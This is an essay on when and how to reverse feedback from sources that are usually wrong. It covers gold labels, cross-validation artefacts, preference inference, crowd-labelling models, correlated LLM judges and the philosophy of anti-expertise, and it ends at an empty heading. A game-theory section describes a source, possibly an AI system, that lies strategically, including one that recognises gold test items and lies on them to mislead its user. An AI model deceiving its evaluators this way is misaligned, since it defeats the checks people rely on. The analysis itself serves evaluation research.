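A handful of gold items can mislead. In three settings where the judge's J was about 0.16, Zhang and Martinez revealed the labels of 5% of the items, or five to seven, and refitted the model without assuming a positive J. Six of the fifteen fits ranked the items in reverse order. Simply counting how often the judge matched the revealed labels would have been about as unreliable. If good and bad items are equally common, a J of 0.16 means 58% accuracy, and a judge with that accuracy gets at least four of seven items wrong about a third of the time.

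Gold labels for 10% of the items also did little to improve the rankings in the seven settings where J was zero or negative. They raised the ranking score from 0.37 to 0.41, while reversing every ranking would have raised it to 0.63. The harder test set had only 100 items, so it had about ten gold labels, two or three of them for correct responses. In simulated data with a J of −0.30, labelling 10% of the items did correct the direction, and the score rose from 0.27 to 0.72. The labels were more useful for estimating the overall share of correct responses. In the seven real settings, they cut the average error from 27 percentage points to 4, partly because the researchers had matched the mix of labelled items to the whole set.

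Gold items also need to resemble the items that the source will judge later, because the source's error rates can change from one model's answers to another's. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a judge's verdicts only where the gold items cover the AI agent being evaluated, and otherwise reporting a range of possible results. If an AI judge has several biases, the auditor may need to determine the sign of each.

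### Picking out the worst performers

A low score is weaker evidence that a source is systematically wrong when someone has searched for low scores. Suppose 1,000 sources make 20 yes-or-no calls each, and a user picks those with five or fewer right and reverses their answers. If all 1,000 are tossing coins, each has a 2.07% chance of doing that badly, so about 21 qualify. Those 21 got 4.6 calls right on average, so their reversed answers look 77% accurate. On the next 20 calls they will average 10 right, with or without reversal. An investor who looks for last year's worst stock picker to bet against runs the same risk.

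The problem remains when some of the sources really are wrong more often than chance. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 are right 20% of the time and the other 990 guess at random. About 8 of the 10 qualify, along with about 20 of the guessers. This group's reversed answers will be about 58% accurate on new calls, far less accurate than they were on the test.

With a stricter threshold of two or fewer right answers, only 0.2 coin-flippers would qualify on average, but four in five of the truly anti-correlated sources would also be excluded. Retesting the original qualifiers on 20 new items works better. Six or seven of the anti-correlated sources would then pass both rounds, along with fewer than one coin-flipper on average. The second score is trustworthy because nobody used it to choose which sources to retest.

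### When the test itself produces scores below chance

Researchers sometimes find that a trained classifier scores below 50% and wonder whether to reverse its predictions. They often measure accuracy by cross-validation, in which they split the data into parts, called folds, and test on each fold after training on the others. In small samples, this procedure can itself produce scores below 50%.

*The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) presents an extreme case that Kohavi described in 1995. A classifier ignores its input and always predicts the more common label in its training data. It is tested on 10 yeses and 10 noes by leaving out one item at a time and training on the rest. When a yes is left out, the training data contain 9 yeses and 10 noes, so the classifier predicts no. When a no is left out, it predicts yes. It is wrong all 20 times, and reversing its predictions would give a perfect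 score. On new data with equal numbers of yeses and noes, it would be right half the time, reversed or not. Other classifiers can show a milder version of this effect when their inputs carry little information, because leaving out an item shifts the balance of the training data towards the opposite label.

Ordinary sampling error adds to the problem. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) reports that in brain-imaging studies, cross-validated accuracy is typically off by about 10 percentage points in either direction, and shows that small samples make errors of this size unavoidable. A useless classifier can therefore easily score 40%. The usual binomial test may not catch this, because it treats the cross-validated predictions as independent. *The Same Analysis Approach* cites work showing that this test finds too many significant results, both above and below chance.

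*Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013) found test accuracies slightly below 50% when predicting cancer stage. It reversed the predictions and reported that they were then more accurate than any ordinary method it had tried. In one version of the data, the reversed predictions were 58.54% accurate, against 46.34% for the best ordinary method. Those figures match 24 and 19 correct answers out of 41. If the test set was that small, random guessing would do at least as well as the reversed model about one time in six. The researchers also had several methods and versions of the data to choose from, which makes a chance result more likely.

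Below-chance learning can also be real. The standard example is "exclusive or", a rule whose answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A learner that sees the answers for (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) has seen an input of 1 only when the answer was 1, so it predicts 1 for (1, 1), but the right answer is 0. Whichever of the four cases is missing, the other three suggest the wrong answer, and reversing the prediction gives the right one. *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020) built three artificial data sets on which naive Bayes, a simple classifier, got every item wrong when it predicted each one after training on all the others.

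Even then, the direction of the feedback depends on how the researcher divides the data. In the same experiments, a small neural network scored above 90% with few folds and well below 50% with more. A learner that has seen all four cases of "exclusive or" can memorise the rule, and reversing its answers would make them all wrong. Before inverting a classifier, a researcher can repeat the whole procedure with the labels randomly shuffled. If the score is still below chance, the test itself is producing the low score.

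### Inferring what a person wants

There is no answer key for what a person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer someone's goals from their behaviour so that a machine can help achieve them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour doesn't reveal whether a person wants something or its opposite, much as unlabelled answers don't reveal whether raters tend to be right or wrong.

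Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using two components. The reward function R gives each action's value to the person in each situation. The planner p is whatever turns these values into behaviour, including the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The behaviour is p(R). To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

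They then define a negative planner, −p, as one that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. In symbols, (−p)(R) = p(−R). Giving the negative planner the negative reward cancels the two signs:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

For example, someone who always picks tea over coffee may value tea more and choose what they value most, or may value coffee more and reliably choose what they value least. Both explanations predict the same choices. A machine that wrongly adopted the second and acted on it competently would always bring the person coffee.

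A preference for simpler explanations cannot separate a person's goals from their exact opposites, even though the second description seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), and the same change works in reverse. In any reasonable programming language, the shortest programs for the two pairs therefore differ in length by a few characters at most.

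Simplicity may even favour wrong answers. One description of a person is that they want nothing and just behave as they do. Another is that they value doing exactly what they do and are therefore perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that both are among the simplest descriptions that fit the person's behaviour. They argue, without proof, that a realistic description is longer because it has to include the details of human bias. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a realistic description would have to reproduce that difference.

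Asking the person what they want doesn't reveal which way the feedback points. In this framework an answer is one more action, so a planner that reliably chooses the worst option would also choose the misleading answer. Finding the direction requires an assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour itself, about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption.

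In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, and Bob could beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win money and think she probably will, judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think he will win, judging by his confidence. In this hand the two goals are exact opposites, but calling fits both. An observer who could look inside Alice's head might find her estimating the odds from the cards, which could settle the matter, but only if the observer could already tell which of her thoughts were about cards.

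### The same problem in a model of choices

Models that learn from human feedback usually handle this with a single number. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback as choices from a set of options, with the probability of each choice proportional to

exp(β · reward)

The rationality parameter, β, determines how strongly a person's choices follow value. When β is very large, the person always picks the best option. When it is 0, they pick at random. As it falls towards minus infinity, they always pick the worst, which Jeon and colleagues call anti-rational. A negative β is the counterpart of a negative J and describes someone who would do better by choosing at random.

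The formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so reversing both signs doesn't change the predicted choices. If a person picks one response over another 88% of the time, the response they usually pick is worth 2 points more when β is 1 and 2 points less when β is −1. Reward models are usually trained with β fixed at 1, which assumes that raters prefer the better response more often than not.

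Comparing several kinds of feedback can reveal which ones conflict. Jeon and colleagues combine sources by multiplying their choice probabilities, with a separate β for each source and one shared reward. Reversing the signs of the reward and every β leaves the product unchanged, so the data show only which sources point the same way. If someone can vouch for one source, as with the trusted annotator, the data also determine the signs of the others.

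### Whether known facts about error are enough

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. Few observers would conclude that a chess player who blunders a queen wanted to lose it. One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is therefore that ordinary knowledge of human error can supply the missing assumption. They largely accept this, and think the agreement shows that people share normative assumptions. They hope that a few of these would let a machine infer the rest from data.

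Researchers have already built some of this knowledge into their models. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that models specific failings, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, while inferring the person's preferences. Another approach starts with a roughly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes. This starting point favours one of the two directions, as starting from the majority vote does in a crowd model.

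The reply doesn't refute the theorem, because claims about human error already depend on assumptions about what people want. A psychologist who reports that people make poor financial choices has assumed that they want more money. These judgments also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann note that cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about the rational answer to well-known decision problems and sometimes change their own minds.

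Such disagreements interfere more with measuring how much someone values a thing than with establishing whether they value it. Two observers may differ about how strongly habit affects a smoker and still agree that the smoker who keeps asking for help wants to quit. They would give the requests a positive β and the cigarette purchases a negative one, at least when the purchases are used as evidence about quitting. Their knowledge of addiction justifies those signs, but it would not justify giving a negative β to the same person's choice of lunch.

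## What theory says when the wrongness varies

The weights and corrections for a constantly wrong source assume that its error rates are the same for every item. Suppose instead that a rater answers yes-or-no questions and gets 10% of the history questions and 90% of the science questions right. If 60% of the questions are about history, the rater's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 42%. Reversing every answer raises it to 58%, and reversing only the history answers raises it to 90%.

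| Share of history questions | Accuracy as given | All answers reversed | Only history answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 82% | 90% |
| 60% | 42% | 58% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 66% | 34% | 90% |

A global reversal works well only when history dominates. When history makes up 60% of the answers, the negative J on history largely cancels the positive J on the other subject, so the overall J is −0.16 and most of the information is lost. Someone who knows which subject an answer concerns gets 0.531 bits from this rater, compared with 0.019 bits from a source with 42% accuracy.

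Pooling subjects can produce a negative J even when J is positive in every subject. For example, a judge might review 100 mathematics answers, 90 of them good, and 100 poems, 10 of them good. The judge approves 30% of the good mathematics answers and 10% of the bad ones, and 90% of the good poems and 70% of the bad ones, so J is 0.2 in both subjects. Across both subjects, the judge approves 36 of the 100 good items and 64 of the 100 bad ones. The pooled J is therefore −0.28, because the judge is stricter in the subject where most items are good. Reversing every verdict would raise overall accuracy from 36% to 64%, but the judge would then favour the worse items within each subject. That would be harmful in GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt.

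### Reversing part of a scale

A context can also be a range of the source's own scores. In the next example, a judge sorts 100 good and 100 bad responses into four score bands, and the user decides how far down the scale to approve responses.

| Score band | Good responses | Bad responses | TPR when approving down to this band | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
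| Second | 10 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Third | 30 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bottom | 10 | 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

J is never negative, so reversing the whole scale would do harm. But the second band is mostly bad and the third is mostly good, so the judge ranks them in the wrong order.

The mistake shows up on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the approval threshold changes. The point for the second band lies below the straight line between the points for the top and third bands. *Repairing concavities in ROC curves* (Flach and Wu, 2005) uses such dips to decide where to invert. The method combines the two better thresholds with a reversed version of the poorer one between them. In the example, the user still approves the top band and rejects the bottom one, but now approves the third band and rejects the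 second. This gives a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, so J is 0.6, higher than at any threshold on the original scale.

Flach and Wu tested the method on 23 data sets. With naive Bayes classifiers and two validation folds, it significantly improved performance on more than half of the data sets and reduced it on only one. With little labelled data, dips also appear by chance. If half the items in each of two neighbouring bands are good and the user labels ten from each, the lower band's sample will contain at least three more good items than the upper band's about 13% of the time.

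### What each extra context costs

The user needs gold items from every context to find out whether the feedback there is mostly right or mostly wrong. Five items per context are enough to tell 10% accuracy from 90% with less than a 1% chance of error. Telling 30% from 70% with the same limit on error takes 31 per context, so ten such contexts would take 310.

A user with a fixed supply of gold items therefore has to limit the number of contexts. For example, a source might be right either 30% or 70% of the time in each context, and the user might have 100 gold items. With 5 contexts of 20 gold items each, the user picks the wrong direction 3.3% of the time, and the corrected feedback is 69% accurate on average. With 20 contexts of 5 gold items each, the user picks the wrong direction 16% of the time, and average accuracy falls to 63%.

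Putting items in the wrong context adds errors too. In the history and science example, an answer that the user files under the wrong subject has a 10% chance of ending up right instead of 90%. Accuracy falls from 90% to 82% if the user misfiles 10% of the questions, and to 58% if the user misfiles 40%, which is no better than reversing everything. Dividing the questions by something irrelevant, such as length, doesn't help. The rater would be 42% accurate in both groups, so the user would reverse both and again get 58%.

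### Two groups of experts

The Dawid–Skene model gives each rater a single set of error rates for all items, which can make it less accurate than a plain majority vote. Gao and Zhou (2016) prove this in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, with an example they credit to Nihar Shah. In the example, about √m of the m items are of a rare type and the rest are of a common type. Half of the raters are right 80% of the time on common items and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse.

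Gao and Zhou prove that when m is large compared with the number of workers, n, the Dawid–Skene estimate has at least a 30% chance of mislabelling at least 1/(8√m) of the items. Adding workers does not improve this figure. With probability at least 1 − exp(−n/200), the majority vote mislabels at most exp(−n/25) of the items, so its errors shrink exponentially as n grows.

With 100 workers and 10,000 items, 100 of them rare, the model estimates that the first group is right about 80% of the time and the second about 50%, because 99% of the items are common. The log-odds weights are then about 1.39 for the first group and 0 for the second. On a rare item, nearly all the weight goes to workers who are guessing rather than to the experts, so the model gets about 50 of the 100 rare items wrong. A majority vote counts everyone equally, so an average of 65 votes out of 100 are correct on either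 type of item, and it gets only about six of the 10,000 items wrong.

Majority voting does worse when each worker's accuracy is constant but experts are scarce. If 100 perfect experts work alongside 9,900 people who guess, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time, while the Dawid–Skene model can identify the experts and use their answers.

No worker in the two-group example is worse than chance. If the first group were right only 20% of the time on the 100 rare items, the Dawid–Skene estimate would get nearly all of them wrong, and the majority vote would get about half wrong. Someone who knew each item's type and each worker's group could reverse the first group's votes on the rare items and get nearly all of them right.

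Gao and Zhou suggest estimating the workers' types along with the labels, but leave open whether such a method would have guarantees. Kim, Lee and Chung provide guarantees for one version in *A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (2021). Their method groups workers by their answers, then gives more weight to the groups that are reliable on each type of item. They also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to classify pictures of athletes from four sports, and found that each worker's accuracy varied widely between sports.

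However, Kim and colleagues assume that every worker is right at least half the time on every type of item, which rules out reversed expertise. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016) make the same assumption in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, where accuracy varies with both the worker and the question. They cite evidence that crowd workers are at worst random.

Without this assumption, many more explanations fit the same answers. In a single context, swapping "good" and "bad" gives a second explanation that fits equally well. If a rater's accuracy in one context implies nothing about their accuracy in the others, the labels can be swapped in each context separately. Ten contexts then allow 2¹⁰ (1,024) equally good explanations, and the user needs outside evidence about all ten contexts to choose between them.

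### A flipped label or a real preference

In the extreme case, every item is its own context. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe preference pairs this way. A rater first forms a true preference, and the label then flips with a probability, e, that depends on the pair. If the rater truly prefers the first response with probability p, the recorded label favours it with probability

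(1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p)

If the labels favor the first response 70% of the time, many combinations of true preference and flip rate could explain it. Raters may always prefer the first response, with 30% of the labels flipped, or prefer it 70% of the time, with no flips. They may even prefer it only 10% of the time, with 75% of the labels flipped, in which case the user should invert the labels. If raters choose the longer response in 70% of pairs, for instance, the user can't tell from the labels whether they value the extra detail or mistake length for quality.

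Collecting more labels for each item helps only partly. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, prove that it takes three labels per item to identify error rates that vary from item to item. The three labels must share the same error rates, be independent of one another given the true answer, and be related to it. Even then, the error rates are identified only up to swapping the possible answers, so it remains unknown whether the labels tend to be right or inverted. When a data set has only one label per item, some methods borrow the labels of the two most similar items, assuming that all three items have the same true answer.

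The theorem also assumes that each item has a true answer. A comparison between two responses may not have one, since people have different tastes. If 70% of people prefer the first response, three randomly chosen raters will agree as often as three raters who each have a 70% chance of picking an objectively better response.

Xu and colleagues narrow the possibilities by assuming that the probability of a flip follows a simple formula based on the lengths of the responses, how predictable a language model finds their text, and the scores the model implicitly gives them. They prove that training on flipped labels leads to the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and that training finds the right flip probabilities if the estimated preferences are already accurate. Each proof assumes what the other concludes, so algorithms built on this formula need a roughly correct starting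 point.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much error is unavoidable without such assumptions. It measures each item's "relative signal strength". With two possible labels, this is the distance of the recorded probability of "good" from one half, divided by the distance of the true probability from one half. If the two probabilities lie on opposite sides of one half, the strength is 0. An item with a true probability of 0.9 and a recorded probability of 0.6 has a strength of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. For a source that errs equally often on good and bad items, the strength is J, or 0 if J is negative.

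If the labels point the wrong way on a share s of the items, no method that learns from these labels alone can guarantee an excess error (mistakes beyond those of the best possible classifier) below s/2. If s is 10%, for example, the excess error is at least 5 percentage points in the worst case. The learner can't tell whether to trust or reverse the labels on those items, so it can do no better than guess. Zhu and colleagues also show that a learner that treats the labels as correct has an excess error of at most s, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. With unlimited data, more sophisticated methods can therefore at best halve this bound. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) likewise finds a minimum error proportional to the amount of noise.

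A similar limit applies to AI agents that learn from rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues about rewards that may be corrupted in any way. Whatever such an agent does, there is some true reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

### Errors that sources share

Adding sources is less useful when they are wrong on the same items. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

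k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent judges with the same error rates would have all been wrong on fewer than one.

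A hidden context can produce this kind of correlation. If 60% of the questions are about history, raters who share the pattern in the history example have an error correlation of 0.63, so any number of them is worth fewer than 1.6 independent raters. With many raters, the majority is right on almost every science question and wrong on almost every history question. Reversing every majority answer gives about 60% accuracy, however many raters take part. Once the user separates the subjects, the correlation disappears, and extra raters become useful again.

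Finding the context in real data is harder. In Kohli's main data set, differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Wrongly answering "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the confusions on items that all nine judges got wrong, so it would be sensible to use gold items on unanimous verdicts of "contradiction". Reweighting the judges, whether with the Dawid–Skene model or by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

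Better judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on preference pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9, and adding five weaker ones raised this to 3.8 because the two groups made different mistakes. Reversing every judge's verdicts would leave the error correlations unchanged.

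A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a few judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. No fixed rule they tested for selecting trustworthy verdicts was best both for this pattern and for errors that most judges share. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the rule. On eight other data sets about factual accuracy, this procedure always chose the plain majority vote.

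### Sources that change over time

Gold items measure a source as it was when it answered them. Its error rates can change later, for example when a verifier scores a model that is still training. If a source's J is −0.6 in January and rises by 0.1 a month, inversion helps for six months, until J reaches 0, and does harm after that. A user who tests the source only in January and inverts it all year gets feedback whose J averages 0.

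Regular testing reduces the problem, but recent gold items are scarce and older ones are out of date. If the user tests this source on 20 gold items a month, half good and half bad, the most accurate estimate of J comes from roughly the last two months, or 43 items. That estimate is typically off by about 0.19, partly from chance and partly because J has changed since the tests. For nearly two months on either side of the crossing point, the true J is within 0.19 of 0, so the user can't be confident of its sign and may do better to ignore the source.

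A rater's accuracy can change abruptly. A rater who has been reading a scale upside down may go from 10% to 90% accuracy overnight after rereading the instructions, and a user who keeps inverting the answers will then make 90% of them wrong. If 30% of the items are good, the rater's approval rate drops from 66% to 34%, which the user could notice without any gold items. If half of the items are good, the approval rate stays at 50% and doesn't reveal the change.

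### A source that reacts to being inverted

A person or an AI system may change its answers after learning that someone inverts them. A small game shows what happens if the source wants the user to be wrong. The source knows the right answer to every question, and the right answer is yes as often as it is no. The user either follows or inverts each answer the source gives. The table gives the user's accuracy.

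| | User follows | User inverts |
|---|---|---|
| Source tells the truth | 100% | 0% |
| Source lies | 0% | 100% |

Game theorists call this game matching pennies. If the source always lies, the user should invert its feedback. The source should then switch to telling the truth, the user should start following it, and the source should go back to lying, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

Both players can choose at random instead. If the source lies with probability q and the user inverts with probability r, the user's accuracy is

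(1 − q)(1 − r) + qr

The user does best by always inverting when q is above one half and always following when q is below it, and is then right with probability max(q, 1 − q). The source therefore does best to lie exactly half the time. The user is then right half the time whatever r is, and the source's J is 0. An adversarial source that always lies provides perfect information only until it discovers that the user is inverting and adapts.

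The source can't reduce a careful user's accuracy below what it would be without the source, because the user can always ignore it. If 80% of the right answers were yes, a user who ignored the source and always said yes would be right 80% of the time.

A user who relies on a simple accuracy test is easier to exploit. Suppose that 10% of the questions account for 90% of the value. A source that lies only on those questions scores 90% on a representative set of gold items, so the user follows it and loses 90% of the value. Weighting the gold items by importance would reveal the problem. A source that can recognise gold items can do even more damage by lying on them and telling the truth elsewhere, so the user inverts good feedback.

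Labels can end up wrong even when the source wants the user to be right. This game has two good outcomes: the source tells the truth and the user follows, or the source gives false answers and the user inverts them. If only one of them switches, the labels are wrong, as when a rater corrects a misunderstanding while the user is still inverting. If the user then notices and stops inverting just as the rater goes back to the old answers to compensate, the labels are wrong again. They can avoid this by agreeing on a date when the rater will correct the mistake and the user will stop inverting.

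## The philosophical argument about anti-experts

Someone who knows that a source is usually wrong can reverse its answers, but it is less clear what to do when the source is their own judgement. *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of bad news about a faculty such as memory or eyesight, which call for very different responses. An unreliable faculty doesn't track the truth very well, while an anti-reliable one tends to be wrong, so its verdict that something is true is evidence that it is false.

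A person with an unreliable faculty should trust it less, and even a small loss of confidence can make them much more willing to accept a correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes Egan and Elga's example of a teacher who learns that his memory is declining. He remembers a student's name as Sarah, then overhears someone call her Kate. If he has ignored the news about his memory, he starts out 99% sure that her name is Sarah, and if he has taken it into account, 90% sure. Suppose he is 20 times as likely to hear "Kate" if her name isn't Sarah as if it is. His confidence then falls from 99% to 83% in the first case, and from 90% to 31% in the second.

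Until the teacher hears "Kate", though, he should still think the student is probably called Sarah. If his memory for names were anti-reliable, remembering "Sarah" would be a reason to think she was called something else.

### Deference and its opposite

Philosophers describe trust in a source with conditional probabilities, which state how likely one thing is given another. In an example from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, someone who treats a weather forecaster as a complete expert on rain satisfies

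P(rain, given that the forecaster's probability of rain is n) = n

Someone who fully defers to a forecaster adopts the forecaster's probability, so a 90% forecast of rain leads them to believe the chance of rain is 90%. Someone who considers the forecaster unreliable might move only from 50% to 60%. Someone who considers the forecaster a perfectly reversed expert would replace a forecast of n with 1 − n, and conclude from a 90% forecast that the chance of rain is 10%. Milder anti-deference requires only that the person's probability go down as the forecaster's goes up.

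People can regard others as anti-experts without contradicting themselves. Christensen recounts Egan and Elga's story of Professor X, a geologist who studies the record of Professor Z and concludes that Z's beliefs about geology are highly inaccurate. She then discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga think she should change her opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert, because her bad record is evidence that her current views are mistaken.

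### Why only suspended judgement is stable

Suppose 80% of the professor's yes-or-no opinions have turned out to be wrong, and she believes a certain rock is volcanic. If this opinion is like the others, there is an 80% chance that the rock isn't volcanic, so she has a reason to drop the belief. But if she switches to the opposite opinion, and her record applies to whatever she ends up believing, the new opinion also has an 80% chance of being wrong, so she has a reason to drop that one too. If she has no opinion about the rock, her record gives her no reason to change her mind.

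A colleague doesn't have this problem. He can ask for her opinion and believe the opposite, and her opinion stays where it was.

A person could invert her own judgments if her first impressions, rather than her settled opinions, were usually wrong. A driver whose hunches about where to turn are usually wrong can notice the hunch and go the other way, treating it like any other source with a bad record. This stops working if she starts to anticipate the correction and her hunches change as a result.

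*Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) describes a drug that makes 80% of people so bad at logic puzzles that they almost always give wrong answers, though they feel normal. A volunteer solves a puzzle and then learns that his coffee contained the drug. He should lose most of his confidence in his answer, even though it happens to be correct. A friend who solved the same puzzle without the drug has no reason to change her mind when she learns that he was drugged. The volunteer also can't just believe the opposite of his answer, because the puzzle has four statements to choose from and rejecting one leaves three.

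### A limit on distrusting oneself

Egan and Elga also prove a limit on how inaccurate a rational person can believe herself to be. They measure inaccuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's probabilities and the outcomes, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who gives every claim a probability of 50% always scores 0.25.

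As Christensen explains in his 2007 paper, they assume that the person's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. They also assume that she is certain what her own probabilities are, and reasonably accurate about them. One claim is enough to show why these assumptions limit her. If she gives a claim a probability of c, she thinks there is a chance c that it is true and her squared error is (1 − c)², and a chance 1 − c that it is false and her squared error is c². Her expected error is therefore

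c(1 − c)² + (1 − c)c² = c(1 − c)

This is never more than 0.25, so a coherent person who knows her own probabilities can't expect to do worse than someone who says 50% to everything.

Suppose that the geologist is 90% sure of each of three claims, and let "anti-expert" mean someone with a Brier score above 0.5.

| False claims | Her Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.81 |

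Suppose a person is 90% confident in each of three claims, and counts as an anti-expert if at least two of them are false. She expects 0.3 false claims, so her probability that two or more are false can't exceed 15%. If she thinks the claims are independent, it is 2.8%.

Now suppose her record convinces her that there is an 80% chance that at least two of the three claims are false. She must then expect at least 1.6 false claims, so her average confidence in the three can be at most 47%. If she lowers her confidence in each to that level, her Brier score will be between 0.22 and 0.28 whichever claims are true, and she will no longer be an anti-expert.

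The same reasoning limits much milder self-doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is more than 99% sure of a claim, knows this, and also thinks there is more than a 5% chance that she is confidently wrong about it. These estimates are inconsistent, because being more than 99% sure of the claim leaves less than a 1% chance that it is false.

### When one can distrust one's own beliefs

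The proof depends on people knowing what they believe, and Christensen doubts that rationality requires certainty about this. In his 2007 paper he imagines psychologists telling him that he probably has a slight belief, of about one in 10,000, that he is the Messiah. Far more people have such beliefs than could be right, so he should think the chance that he is the Messiah is less than one in a million, even if he has this belief. He can coherently distrust the belief as long as he thinks he is unlikely to have it.

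The conflict appears when he is confident that he holds the belief and really does hold it. Suppose he is 80% sure tomorrow will be sunny, but suspects he is too optimistic, and thinks the chance of sun is only 60% if his confidence is 80%. Suppose he is also 90% sure that his confidence is 80%. His probability of sun should then be 0.9 × 0.6, plus something between 0 and 0.1 for the cases in which he has misjudged his own confidence. That puts it between 54% and 64%, below his actual confidence of 80%.

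Christensen points out that this arithmetic doesn't depend on the belief being his own. If his wife is also 80% sure of sun, and he is confident of that, he can't dismiss her as an optimist while being 80% sure himself. People usually have to respect their own beliefs more than other people's because they always agree with themselves and generally know what they think. Likewise, nobody can coherently treat a source as an anti-expert on a topic while knowingly sharing its opinions, since reversing the source's answers would mean reversing their own.

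### Sorensen's refusal and Bommarito's reply

Egan and Elga extended an older argument by the philosopher Roy Sorensen. In his simplest definition, someone is an anti-expert about a claim if she believes it and it is false, or doesn't believe it and it is true. Suppose that she believes the claim and knows that she does. Then she thinks that the claim is true and that she believes it, which contradicts her being an anti-expert about it. A similar contradiction arises if she doesn't believe the claim. Sorensen concluded that a consistent person with perfect knowledge of her own beliefs can't believe that she is an anti-expert.

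This definition is stricter than the one that fits the geologist, and under it even suspending judgement is unstable. Earl Conee imagined a device that makes a person believe that their brain is in a certain state exactly when it isn't. A neurologist who has watched the device work many times puts it on her own head. If she believes that her brain is in that state, it isn't. If she suspends judgement, she doesn't believe it, so her brain is in that state. But once she works this out, she believes it, and the belief is false.

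Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* describes how the two philosophers responded. Conee thought that the neurologist may suspend judgement instead of drawing the obvious conclusion. Sorensen thought this set too low a standard of rationality. In his view, she should refuse to believe that the device works on her, however good the evidence, because it will always be more reasonable to conclude that the device has malfunctioned. He allowed her to become somewhat more confident that she is an anti-expert, but not to believe it outright.

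Some cases involve no evidence, so refusing to accept the evidence doesn't help. Raleigh's example is the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where "this" refers to everything in the thinker's mind, including the thought itself. The thought is false whenever someone believes it. Someone who only considers believing it can see that they aren't in the state that believing it would produce, so what they would have believed is true. They can work this out by reflection alone, without relying on a device that could be at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives a shorter medieval example from John Buridan, "You do not believe this sentence." An observer who knows what you believe can tell whether the sentence is true, but you can't work that out from your own error.

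These cases are peculiar because the belief changes what is true. The geologist's opinion doesn't affect whether a rock is volcanic, so she can suspend judgement without making either answer true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on self-doubt raises a more practical objection, that Egan and Elga give her no reason to revise her views. If she believes only that she used to be an anti-expert, her present opinions may be fine. To have a reason to change them, she must give some credence to the possibility that they are just as bad. One answer is that she can take this possibility seriously while she is changing her mind, and no longer needs to once she has finished. The Brier limit applies only to coherent beliefs, and hers may not be coherent until then.

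Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, rejects the claim that people like us can never rationally consider ourselves anti-experts, and describes cases in which doing so makes real people more rational. This could happen because people can't always drop a belief when they find a reason to. The driver may remain convinced that the station is to the left while believing that her sense of direction misleads her. These beliefs conflict, but the second may make her check a map. Egan and Elga's proof shows that this combination is incoherent for someone who knows her own mind, but not that she would be better off with the first belief alone.

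### Whether foolish people are reliably wrong

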